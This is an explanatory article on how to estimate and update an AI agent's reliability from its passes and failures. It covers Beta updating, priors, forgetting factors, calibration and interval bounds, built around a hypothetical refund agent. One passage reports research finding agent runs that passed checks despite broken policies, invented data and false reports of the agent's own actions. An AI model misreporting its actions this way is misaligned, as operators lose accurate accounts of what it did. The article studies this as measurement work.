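# How an AI agent's confidence should change with its successes and failures, and when it should abstain

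## What an agent's confidence refers to, and what counts as evidence for it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model (a program that produces text) carries out tasks by calling tools that search databases, edit files, send messages or move money. Companies use agents to answer customers and write code, often without a person approving each step. Over time, an agent builds up a history in which some tasks pass a check, some fail, and some of its statements contradict one another. Someone has to judge from this history how likely the next task is to go right, then decide whether the agent should act, ask a question first or leave the case alone. Statisticians worked on versions of this problem long before language models existed. Language models complicate it because the same model can handle the same request differently on two occasions, and because the confidence it states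 may have little to do with its history.

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, reads the shop's policy, and either pays the refund or rejects the claim. The shop has checked 40 of these cases. The agent passed 36 and failed 4, a pass rate of 0.90.

### Claims, attempts and classes of task

An agent's confidence is the probability that the agent, or a system tracking it, currently assigns to a claim being true, a task attempt being correct, or success on a class of tasks. If an agent tells a customer that a parcel arrived on 3 March, confidence in the claim is the probability assigned to the parcel having arrived that day. Confidence in the task attempt is the probability assigned to the agent having handled the customer's case correctly from start to finish. Confidence can also be about a class of tasks, such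 as refund cases. The agent's true probability of success on those cases is its reliability, written θ, which nobody observes.

If case 41 passes and the check is sound, the pass shows that the agent succeeded on that attempt. It changes the estimate of θ only slightly, because it adds one case to forty others. It may give almost no evidence about the claims the agent made along the way, since the agent can pay the right amount after giving the customer a wrong delivery date. The same applies to a failure, since most of the agent's statements in a failed case may have been true.

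Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish between an attempt and a class for the narrowest possible class, a single question put to a model repeatedly. Models pick their words partly at random, so a model's chance of answering correctly can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, even though each answer is either right or wrong. This distinction affected how well the researchers could predict whether at least one of 64 attempts at a maths problem would succeed. For the model Qwen3-8B, knowing for certain whether one sampled answer was correct gave a mean squared error of 0.154, while an imperfect estimate of the model's underlying chance gave 0.013.

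When the class covers many different tasks, θ is an average and can hide large differences between them. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, repeats each task with the same request and the same database, so that only the models' random sampling varies. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) ran GPT-5 four times on each of τ-bench's retail tasks. The success rate was 0.79. GPT-5 passed all four trials on 58% of the tasks and at least one trial on 92%. If every task had carried the same 0.79 chance, with independent trials, those shares would have been about 39% and 99.8%. GPT-5's chance of success was therefore close to 1 on some tasks and close to 0 on others. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a newer test of multi-stage analytical work, contains an extreme case. On one group of tasks, whatever GPT-6 Astra got right at least once in three attempts, it got right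 all three times.

The refund agent's 0.90 could likewise mean that every refund has a one-in-ten chance of failing, or that the agent always handles ordinary refunds correctly and always fails on another kind, such as partial returns. Statisticians call choosing which cases to group together the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. A narrower class fits the next case better but leaves fewer past cases to learn from.

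### Passes, contradictions and abstentions

A verifier decides whether an attempt passes or fails. It can be a test suite, a rule, a person or another model. For refunds, it can be a mechanical rule. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes the rule used in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The rule compares the final state of the database with the expected state, in which, for example, an order's status is "refunded".

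A pass of this kind doesn't always mean that the agent succeeded. Cao and colleagues checked runs that τ-bench had passed for broken policies, invented data and false reports of the agent's actions. They found such violations in 27% to 78% of the passes by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, depending on the model and the domain. GPT-5 did most of the judging, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, though the researchers also examined 131 cases by hand. Verifiers can also fail an agent that was right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. The agents' confidence matched their results noticeably better on the remaining 26. An agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the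 verifier marks it wrong. Counting the refund agent's 36 passes as 36 successes assumes that the verifier makes neither kind of error.

Contradictions are another kind of evidence. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave in their answers, counts two statements as contradictory only if they concern the same thing under the same conditions and at the same time, cannot both be true, and have not been withdrawn by the model. "I have refunded €80" and "no refund has gone out" in one message meet this test, but "your order is pending" at noon and "your order is refunded" at one o'clock do not, because they describe different times. As *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) points out, a model's statements can contradict each other whatever the truth is, so nobody needs the right answer to detect the contradiction. The contradiction alone proves only that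 at least one statement is false. A statement can also conflict with a record, as when an agent reports an action that its log does not contain or a price that no tool returned. In that case, one can usually tell from the log which side is wrong.

Abstention means withholding an answer or action, whether by declining, asking for clarification or handing the case over. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, define it narrowly. They exclude an agent that stops midway without explanation and one that voices doubts but still pays the refund. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) treats abstention as a choice of next step, in which the agent asks for the one missing item, runs a small, bounded check, or passes the case to a person along with what it has tried so far.

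### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties, and both can be measured from a list of confidences and outcomes. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency, so if an agent is calibrated, 80% of the cases given 0.8 succeed. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups cases by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate, weighting each group by its size. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to the tasks that succeed. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). It reflects both calibration and discrimination,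 and lower is better.

Here are three invented versions of the refund agent, all with the same 36 passes and 4 failures.

| Agent | Confidence on the 40 cases | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 on every case | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.60 on the 36 passes, 0.50 on the 4 failures | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| C | 1.00 on 30 cases, all passes; 0.60 on 10 cases, 6 of them passes | 0 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

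Agent A has calibration without discrimination. Its confidence accurately forecasts how many refunds will go wrong, but it can't help a reviewer choose which ones to check because every case has the same number. Agent B's confidence separates the failures from the successes but is poorly calibrated. Its numbers imply about 16 failures in 40, yet a reviewer who opened every case below 0.55 would catch all four actual failures. B is much easier to repair, because relabelling 0.60 as 1 and 0.50 as 0 fixes it on this record, while no relabelling can separate A's cases.

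Real models come close to both patterns. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) describes a more extreme version of A's case, in which a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% on every item has almost no calibration error but discriminates between right and wrong answers no better than chance. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families showed B's pattern, separating right from wrong answers well but with poor calibration.

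Improving calibration may do little for discrimination. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) fitted a simple statistical model to traces of runs by agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard question set, the agents' stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.656, which the statistical model reduced to 0.031. AUROC, which measures discrimination, rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. When agents fail most of the questions, lowering every confidence score removes most of the calibration error. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern across 15 models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination had improved on τ-bench and not on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended assistant tasks.

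When a model's confidence only weakly separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, filtering out errors also discards many correct answers. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model with an AUROC of 0.71 must withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. At 0.85, the top of the range the paper reports for realistic factual questions, it must still withhold about 28%.

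### Stated confidence and computed confidence

An operator can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for this number before, during and after each task. The timing matters because the agent has seen different things at each point. The operator can also compute a confidence number outside the model, using the probabilities the model gave to its own words, agreement between repeated runs, or the model's record of passes and failures.

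In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on τ²-bench and found that neither stated confidence nor measures based on word probabilities did well. Depending on the model and domain, AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.69 for stated confidence and from 0.47 to 0.66 for the word-probability measures. Repeated runs don't require access to word probabilities, but they take too much computation to be practical over long tasks.

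*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict their own mistakes better than other models can. It trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict both their own and each other's correctness on exam questions. When they saw only the question and not the answer, neither had an advantage in predicting itself. Past results did help: a small model trained on those of eight other models predicted Qwen3-32B's correctness with a calibration error of 0.029, against 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own confidence. These are older open models answering questions, so the results may not carry over to current agents. There is also some evidence that models have an advantage in describing themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of itself help predict its behaviour better than explanations written by other models.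 The two findings are compatible, because predicting what a model will do is different from predicting whether it will be right.

If the refund agent uses its plain pass rate as its confidence, it assigns 0.90 to every new case, as agent A does in the table. A record can provide discrimination only if someone splits it by features of the case, such as the amount or the type of return, or combines it with a signal that varies from case to case.

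### Ignorance and chance

More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the standard example of a fair coin: a forecaster can't do better than 50%, however much more information they get.

The refund agent shows how the two combine. Suppose the shop thinks θ is either 0.85 or 0.95, with equal probability. Its confidence in the next refund is 0.90, and the variance of that outcome is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. This splits exactly into two parts:

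$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.95 \times 0.05)}_{\text{chance: } 0.0875} + \underbrace{(0.05)^2}_{\text{ignorance of } \theta:\ 0.0025} = 0.09$$

Learning θ precisely would remove less than 3% of the uncertainty about the next refund, but most of the uncertainty about how many of the next 1,000 refunds will pass. The variance from chance grows in proportion to the number of refunds, reaching 87.5 at 1,000, while the variance from not knowing θ grows with the square of that number, reaching 2,500. A longer record is therefore very useful to a shop setting its budget for errors, but of little use to a customer waiting on one refund.

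The line between pure noise and uncertainty that can be reduced is less firm for agents than for coins. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that a tool's unreliability looks like pure noise at the moment it answers, but the agent can often reduce that noise by asking again or checking another source. They also match remedies to kinds of uncertainty. The agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request, and should search for a missing fact or hand the case over.

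### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step of a refund can give the wrong confidence for the whole refund, even when each step's confidence is calibrated, because the steps may not be independent. Lin and colleagues give a two-step example in which one fair coin decides both steps. A confidence of 1/2 in each step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 1/4. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, the run succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the run never succeeds.

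For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ between their outcomes, the probability that both succeed is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes (for a step that succeeds with probability p, the square root of p times 1 − p). Step confidences carry no information about ρ. The gap widens with length. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time give a product of 0.60, while the true chance that all ten succeed can be anything from 0.50, if no two steps ever fail together, to 0.95, if they always do. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers other summaries of a run: the confidence at the last step, the lowest, and the average. With ten steps at 0.95, each of these gives 0.95, the top of the possible range.

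Multiplying step probabilities does work if each one is the probability that the step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Lin and colleagues found that in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, steps tended to succeed or fail together for both models they tested, so multiplying the steps' separate success probabilities gave too low a figure for the whole run. Both calculations assume that one failed step ruins the run. But agents often retry a failed call or change their plan, and then knowing whether each step succeeded isn't enough to determine whether the run did. The direct test is to compare the agent's confidence in the whole run with how the run ended. The shop's 40 checked refunds allow this because its verifier looks at the finished case.

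## Updating the estimated success rate after each pass or failure

The refund agent's plain pass rate of 0.90 is a reasonable estimate of θ because it is based on 40 cases. The same calculation works badly on short records, since it gives 1 after a single pass, gives 0 after a single failure, and is undefined before the first case. The standard remedy is to treat θ as uncertain by spreading probability over all its possible values and shifting that probability after each outcome.

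### The Beta-Bernoulli update

Suppose each refund passes with probability θ, independently of the others, and the verifier is sound. For any given θ, a particular sequence of S passes and F failures then has probability θ^S(1 − θ)^F. By Bayes' rule, the belief about θ after seeing the sequence is proportional to the earlier belief (the prior) multiplied by this probability. A convenient family of priors is the beta distribution, Beta(α, β), whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1). Multiplying the two gives

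$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}\times\theta^{S}(1-\theta)^{F}=\theta^{\alpha+S-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta+F-1}$$

which is the density of another beta distribution, Beta(α + S, β + F), up to a constant. A program that tracks the agent therefore needs only two counters. It adds 1 to α after a pass and 1 to β after a failure, and the order of the outcomes makes no difference.

The mean of Beta(α, β) is α/(α + β). This is also the probability that the next case passes, because that probability is the average of θ over its distribution. Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every value of θ is equally likely. Starting from this prior, 36 passes and 4 failures give Beta(37, 5), which has a mean of 37/42 ≈ 0.881. The most probable value of θ is 36/40 = 0.90. The mean is lower because the distribution extends further below 0.90 than above it.

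With a uniform prior, the mean after S passes in n cases is (S + 1)/(n + 2). Statisticians call this the rule of succession, and it goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who applied it to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It gives 1/2 before any cases, 2/3 after one pass, and 0.976 after 40 passes out of 40, and it stays below 1 however long the run of passes.

If case 41 passes, the refund agent's mean rises by about 0.003 to 38/43 = 0.884. If it fails, the mean drops by about 0.02 to 37/43 = 0.860. In general, if m is the current mean and N = α + β, a pass raises m by (1 − m)/(N + 1) and a failure lowers it by m/(N + 1). A failure therefore moves the refund agent's estimate 7.4 times as far as a pass does.

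Failures need no extra weight on top of this. The two movements already balance when weighted by their probabilities, m for a pass and 1 − m for a failure, so the expected change is zero. An added penalty would push the estimate below the true rate. A failure may do far more harm than a pass does good, which is a reason to require more confidence before acting, but it doesn't change how likely the next failure is. For an agent that usually fails, the asymmetry is reversed, and a rare pass moves the estimate most.

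Beta(37, 5) also indicates how far θ may plausibly lie from 0.881, which is the starting point for error bounds. A program outside the model can do all of this arithmetic. Whether a language model revises its own stated confidence this way is an empirical question.

### Choosing the prior

The effect of a prior is easiest to see by writing the updated mean as a weighted average. If N₀ = α₀ + β₀ and the prior mean is m₀ = α₀/N₀, then

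$$\frac{\alpha_0+S}{N_0+n}=\frac{N_0}{N_0+n}\,m_0+\frac{n}{N_0+n}\cdot\frac{S}{n}$$

The prior acts like N₀ earlier cases with a pass rate of m₀. A uniform prior acts like two imaginary cases, one pass and one failure. After 40 real refunds, those two cases carry less than 5% of the weight in the estimate.

Someone who knows something about the task can choose a better m₀. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) sets the prior mean by how one agent's output feeds another. The mean is 0.9 if the first agent always produces output, 0.7 if it produces a list of varying length, and 1/3 if it chooses one of three routes. Each prior counts as two cases, so the data soon outweigh it. In the paper's worked example, an estimate starting at 0.70 rises to 0.85 after two successes, falls to 0.68 after a failure, and rises to 0.73 after another success. A prior counting as 20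 cases would have kept the estimate between 0.69 and 0.73.

The table applies four priors to the refund agent.

| Prior | Worth in cases | Mean before any case | After one failure | After 36 passes and 4 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Beta(1.8, 0.2) | 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Beta(18, 2) | 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 20 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

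After 40 cases, the two weak priors give nearly the same estimate. The last row shows the danger of a strong prior centered on the wrong value, with the estimate still more than 0.10 below the observed rate.

Even the uniform prior has a cost. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, calculated when the updated mean has a lower expected squared error than the plain pass rate. With a uniform prior, it does so only if

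$$\theta(1-\theta)\ \ge\ \frac{n}{8n+4}$$

After one case, the condition holds for any θ between about 0.09 and 0.91. As the record grows, the range narrows towards 0.15 to 0.85. If the refund agent's θ is 0.90, the plain pass rate is slightly more accurate after 40 cases, with a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.049 for the estimate pulled towards 0.5. The difference is tiny, but it shows that, contrary to a common assumption, pulling an estimate towards the middle is not always safer. For an agent that does well on a mature task, a prior centred on the results of similar agents makes more sense than one centred on 0.5.

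### Beta reputation and subjective logic

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposes rating traders in online marketplaces by adding up their positive feedback r and negative feedback s, then computing (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), which is Laplace's rule. Feedback can be fractional, so a partly satisfactory deal can count as half a success and half a failure. A shop could score an AI agent's refund the same way if the agent paid the right amount but gave the customer a wrong delivery date.

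Adding up feedback from several sources assumes that the sources are independent. This assumption is easy to break with an agent's logs, where a test suite, a reviewer and a customer may all report the same bad refund. Counting that one failure three times makes the agent's record look worse and longer than it is.

Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that a trader can't build a reputation on trivial ones. But this weighting turns the estimate into something like a success rate per euro, and if a large refund counts as ten cases, the record will seem to contain more evidence than it does. Keeping separate records for small and large refunds avoids both problems.

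The same counts can be expressed in subjective logic, a system for reasoning with uncertain probabilities that Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, had set out earlier. It replaces a single probability with an opinion made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1:

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The refund agent's opinion is 0.857 belief, 0.095 disbelief and 0.048 uncertainty. Belief plus half the uncertainty gives 0.881 again. An untested agent has an uncertainty of 1, and one with 50 passes and 50 failures has an uncertainty of 0.02, so a reviewer can tell them apart even though both have a mean of 0.5. But this uncertainty depends only on the number of cases, so it can't be used as an error bound. It is the same for 20 passes out of 20 as for 10 out of 20, even though the beta distribution is much narrower for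 the perfect record.

Subjective logic can also discount reports from a source that may be unreliable, such as a language model acting as verifier. The agent multiplies the source's belief and disbelief by its own belief in the source, and moves the remainder into uncertainty. A pass reported by a verifier with three good reports and no bad ones then counts as half a pass. If the verifier has three good and three bad reports, it counts as 0.29 of a pass. The rule treats a poor verifier as uninformative, which suits one that makes random mistakes. It doesn't correct for bias, so a verifier that passes everything would still push the estimate towards 1, only more slowly.

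### Fixed-step rules

The beta update moves the mean towards the latest outcome. If y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean goes from m to m + (y − m)/(N + 1), so the steps get smaller as the record grows. Some agent systems instead use steps that never shrink.

*Compiled Memory* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes Atlas, a system that extracts lessons from an agent's past work and writes them into the agent's instructions. Each lesson has a confidence c that starts at 0.5. When new evidence corroborates the lesson, c moves 70% of the way to 1, becoming 1 − 0.3(1 − c). When new evidence contradicts it, c moves only 30% of the way to 0, becoming 0.7c.

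These unequal steps make c too high. Suppose a share p of the events are corroborations, in random order. The expected value of c after the next event is

$$p\,(0.7+0.3c)+(1-p)\,0.7c \;=\; 0.7p+(0.7-0.4p)\,c$$

Setting this equal to c gives the long-run average:

$$\bar c=\frac{0.7p}{0.3+0.4p}$$

A source that is right 50% of the time gets an average confidence of 0.70, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.84. The average confidence is higher than the source's true success rate whenever that rate is strictly between 0 and 1.

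Confidence also never settles, however long the record. Right after a corroboration, c is at least 0.7, and right after a contradiction it is at most 0.7, so which side of 0.7 it falls on depends only on the latest event. The final value depends heavily on the order of events. For the refund agent's 36 passes and 4 failures, the rule ends near 1.00 if the failures came first and at 0.24 if they came last. The beta update gives 0.881 in both cases, which is right if θ has stayed the same.

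Atlas adds a lesson to the instructions once confidence in that lesson reaches 0.85. A lesson that starts at 0.5 needs only one corroboration to get there, whereas the beta update from a uniform prior would need five in a row. Rhodes and Kang report that the rewritten instructions raised GPT-4o's score for extracting contract clauses from 61.9% to 70.5%. This gain is little evidence for the confidence rule, because their ablations changed the training data, quality controls and added instructions but not the step sizes. Each lesson also had to pass other checks before Atlas stored it.

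A second rule comes from Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*. Pairs of agents running the model gpt-oss:20b look at the same strange object and try to name it with the same invented word. An agent's confidence in its word starts at 0, gains 0.25 after a match and loses 0.20 after a mismatch, and always stays between 0 and 1. If matches occur with probability p, the expected change away from the limits is

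$$0.25p-0.20(1-p)=0.45p-0.20$$

This is positive whenever p exceeds 4/9, or about 44%, so confidence can drift upward even if the agent fails more often than it succeeds. Four matches in a row from the start are enough to reach complete certainty. Groups of up to twenty agents using the rule still settled on shared words in every configuration tested. A crude score is good enough for deciding when an agent should keep its own word and when it should adopt its partner's, but it would be badly misleading if read as a probability of success.

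### When reliability changes

Steps that never shrink do have one advantage, which is that they respond to change. If an agent passes 900 of its first 1,000 cases and its reliability then drops to 0.6, the beta update will still give about 0.87 after another 100 cases. The usual fix is a forgetting factor γ, slightly below 1, which shrinks the old counts before each new outcome. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *The Silent Scholar Problem*, use it to model an agent's belief in statements whose support may shift over time:

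$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+y,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+(1-y)$$

The total count N = α + β follows N ← γN + 1. It levels off at N = 1/(1 − γ), the equilibrium sample size, where forgetting removes as much as each new case adds. From then on, the estimate moves a constant fraction 1 − γ of the way towards each new outcome. Because this fraction is the same for passes and failures, the estimate's long-run average equals the true success rate, unlike in Atlas.

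A smaller γ gives faster adaptation and a noisier estimate. The table shows the trade for an agent already at equilibrium.

| γ | Equilibrium sample size | Cases needed to move halfway to a new reliability | Standard deviation of the estimate if θ stays at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.021 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.007 |

With γ = 0.95, the refund agent's estimate would often wander between 0.85 and 0.95 while nothing about the agent had changed.

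Chong and colleagues simulated this tradeoff with 100 statements. The chance that a piece of evidence supported a statement was 0.8 for 500 steps, then flipped to 0.2. The estimate with γ = 0.95 was noisy but recovered quickly. The estimate with γ = 0.999 was the most accurate before the flip but recovered more slowly than an estimate with no forgetting. Chong and colleagues attribute this to a memory of about 1,000 observations, against 500 for the estimate without forgetting. That can't be the reason, because their own formula gives a total count of only about 395 after 500 steps at γ = 0.999. The general tradeoff still follows from the mathematics, but the slower recovery at γ = 0.999 than with no forgetting remains unexplained.

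Forgetting also limits how high the estimated success rate can go if the prior doesn't fade. In the version above the prior fades too, so a long run of passes takes the mean to 1 and the caution of Laplace's rule disappears. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, keep the uniform prior and let only the outcomes fade. The total count then can't exceed 2 + 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this limit is 12, so even an agent that never fails can't get above 11/12, or about 0.917. An operator who requires an estimated success rate of 0.99 would need a γ of about 0.99 or more.

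Whether forgetting helps depends on how often reliability changes. ElSalamouny and colleagues studied a simulated agent that switches at random between four states, with success probabilities of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. When the agent changed state at more than half of the steps, it was best to forget nothing, because the last few outcomes are then little help in predicting the next one and the long-run average is the better forecast. Forgetting helped only when changes were rare, and even then the error depended heavily on the exact forgetting factor, γ. They cite a rule of thumb, γ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of cases over which behaviour stays the same, but they note that nobody had offered a way to estimate m.

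Operators of AI agents often know exactly when an agent changed, because they installed a new model, rewrote the instructions or replaced a tool. Wu and colleagues treat outcomes as interchangeable only while the model, the software around it and the version of its instructions stay the same. After an upgrade, the old record comes from a different, though probably similar, agent. Discounting that record once, at the time of the upgrade, fits this situation better than gradual forgetting.

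Suppose the shop upgrades its refund agent and keeps a quarter of the old record, so that 36 passes and 4 failures become 9 and 1. With the uniform prior, this gives Beta(10, 2) and a mean of 0.833. If the new version passes 7 of its first 10 cases, the estimate falls to 0.773. It would be 0.846 if the shop had kept the whole record, and 0.667 if it had kept none. The right fraction to keep depends on how much earlier upgrades changed the results. If only one tool changed, the shop should discount only the old results from tasks that use it.

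The shop can also keep the 40 cases themselves. If it can replay them against a copy of the database, it gets 40 new outcomes for the new version before any customer uses it. This works only if nobody used those cases to tune the upgrade.

Some changes happen without notice, such as when a provider alters a model. For these, Chong and colleagues suggest shrinking the total count whenever outcomes differ too much from the estimate, so that the next few cases count for more. They did not test this method, and setting the threshold too low would discard good records after ordinary bad luck.

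### Pooling across task types

In the earlier table of invented refund agents, Agent C passed 30 out of 30 cases in one group and 6 out of 10 in another. Suppose the first group is ordinary refunds and the second is partial returns. With a uniform prior, pooling all 40 cases gives an estimated success rate of 0.881 for both groups, which is too low for ordinary refunds and much too high for partial returns. Estimating each group separately gives 0.969 for ordinary refunds and 0.583 for partial returns, but the estimate for partial returns is based on only ten cases.

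Partial pooling is a compromise in which results on other tasks supply the prior for each type. Say the agent does many other kinds of work for the shop, with success rates that average 0.90. The weight of the prior should depend on how much those rates differ. If they have mean m and standard deviation τ, the matching beta prior is worth

$$N_0=\frac{m(1-m)}{\tau^2}-1$$

cases. If the rates differ little, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the prior is worth 35 cases and the estimate for partial returns is 0.83. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the prior is worth only 3 cases and the estimate is 0.67. The more the task types vary, the less the agent's other work can say about partial returns. An operator with only two or three task types can't measure this variation well and has to make a judgement about it.

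Pooling is riskiest when a long record of success on easy tasks raises confidence in a hard one. Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. An AI agent can produce the same effect without bad intentions, because a thousand correct €10 refunds can make its first €5,000 refund look safe.

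A pooled rate can also change when the agent hasn't. If partial returns grow from a quarter of the shop's cases to half, agent C's expected pass rate drops from 0.90 to 0.80. An estimate that uses a forgetting factor would fall as if the agent had become worse, although θ for each type of case is the same. The operator should check whether the mix of work has shifted before concluding that an agent has declined.

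### Bayesian-Agent

Wu and colleagues tested whether such records can improve an agent's work. Their system, Bayesian-Agent, keeps the model fixed and tracks the agent's skills, which are reusable written procedures included in its instructions. After each checked task, the system updates the success estimate for the skill used, starting from a uniform prior. It also counts how often passes and failures occur with features such as the type of task, the way it failed and the time taken, and uses these counts to adjust the estimate to the circumstances.

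The system then uses fixed thresholds to decide what to do with the skill. It retires a skill that has failed at least three times if its estimated success rate is below 0.45. Otherwise, after two failures of the same kind, it adds a specific correction, such as a reminder to check that the output file exists. It can also split a skill that covers varied situations or shorten one that works well. The system shows the model the edited text but never the estimates.

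The researchers compared Bayesian-Agent with a version that used the plain pass rate, testing both with DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro on 40 financial tasks from RealFin-Bench. With the system's own agent software, Bayesian-Agent solved 28 tasks with each model, while the plain-rate version solved 15 with Flash and 18 with Pro.

Most of the gap comes from the plain-rate version's poor results. The same software without skill editing solved 25 tasks with Flash and 26 with Pro, so editing skills by the plain rate did considerable harm, often because runs ended without producing the required file. Bayesian-Agent solved three more tasks than the software without skill editing when using Flash and two more when using Pro, which could easily be chance in a set of 40. With different agent software, GenericAgent, Bayesian-Agent and the plain-rate version both solved 21 tasks with Flash, while Bayesian-Agent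 solved 26 with Pro and the plain-rate version solved 23.

Updating skills during a run sometimes made results worse. With Flash on GenericAgent, accuracy on Lifelong AgentBench, a set of sequential database tasks, fell from 90% to 85%. With Flash on another agent program, MiniSWEAgent, accuracy fell from 60% to 55% on RealFin-Bench and from 100% to 95% on SOP-Bench, which tests written industrial procedures. Other results improved, and the largest gain on GenericAgent was from 80% to 95% on SOP-Bench. These benchmarks had 20 to 40 tasks each, so a change of five percentage points means one or two tasks.

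The system did better in a second mode, in which it learned from a finished run and then repeated only the failed tasks. With Flash on GenericAgent, accuracy rose from 80% to 95% on SOP-Bench, from 90% to 100% on Lifelong AgentBench and from 45% to 65% on RealFin-Bench. But repeating only failures can't lower a score, and some failed tasks would pass on a second attempt without any help, as happened with GPT-5 in Cao and colleagues' repeated trials on τ-bench. Wu and colleagues report no comparison with plain retries, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the edited skills.

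Their design also has the problem of a changing agent. After the system edits a skill, later outcomes come from a new version, and by the researchers' own assumptions they no longer belong with the earlier ones. Yet the published algorithm doesn't reset or discount the counts after an edit. If an edit fixes a skill, the new version must therefore succeed enough times to outweigh the old version's failures before the estimate reflects the repair. The paper reports how many tasks the agent solved, but not whether the estimates matched the skills' actual success rates.

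## How error bounds narrow, and what makes them too narrow

The refund agent's pass rate is 0.90 after 36 passes in 40 cases, and it would still be 0.90 after 360 passes in 400. The longer record rules out many more values of θ, so its error bounds are narrower. The standard formulas for these bounds assume that the number of cases was fixed in advance, that the outcomes are independent, and that the verifier is always right. When one of these assumptions fails, the bounds are usually too narrow.

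### Credible and confidence intervals

A 95% credible interval contains θ with probability 0.95, given the prior and the record. With a uniform prior, the refund agent's record gives Beta(37, 5). Cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% of that distribution leaves an interval from 0.77 to 0.96.

A 95% confidence interval needs no prior, and its 95% describes the method. If many shops each checked 40 cases and used the same method, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true θ of the agent they checked, whatever those values were. People often misread this as a 95% chance that θ lies in the one interval a shop has calculated, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out.

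With a weak prior and a few dozen cases, the two kinds of interval are nearly the same. They differ more when the prior is strong or when someone keeps recalculating the interval as results come in.

### The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

The textbook 95% confidence interval for a pass rate p̂ over n attempts is p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 36 passes in 40 attempts, this gives 0.81 to 0.99. The formula is unreliable when p̂ is near 0 or 1. After 40 passes in 40 attempts, the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value 1, which wrongly implies that the agent can never fail.

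The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by calculating the standard error from θ instead of from p̂. It contains every θ for which the observed pass rate is no more than z standard errors away:

$$(\hat p-\theta)^2\le z^2\,\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}$$

Solving this quadratic for θ gives the two limits:

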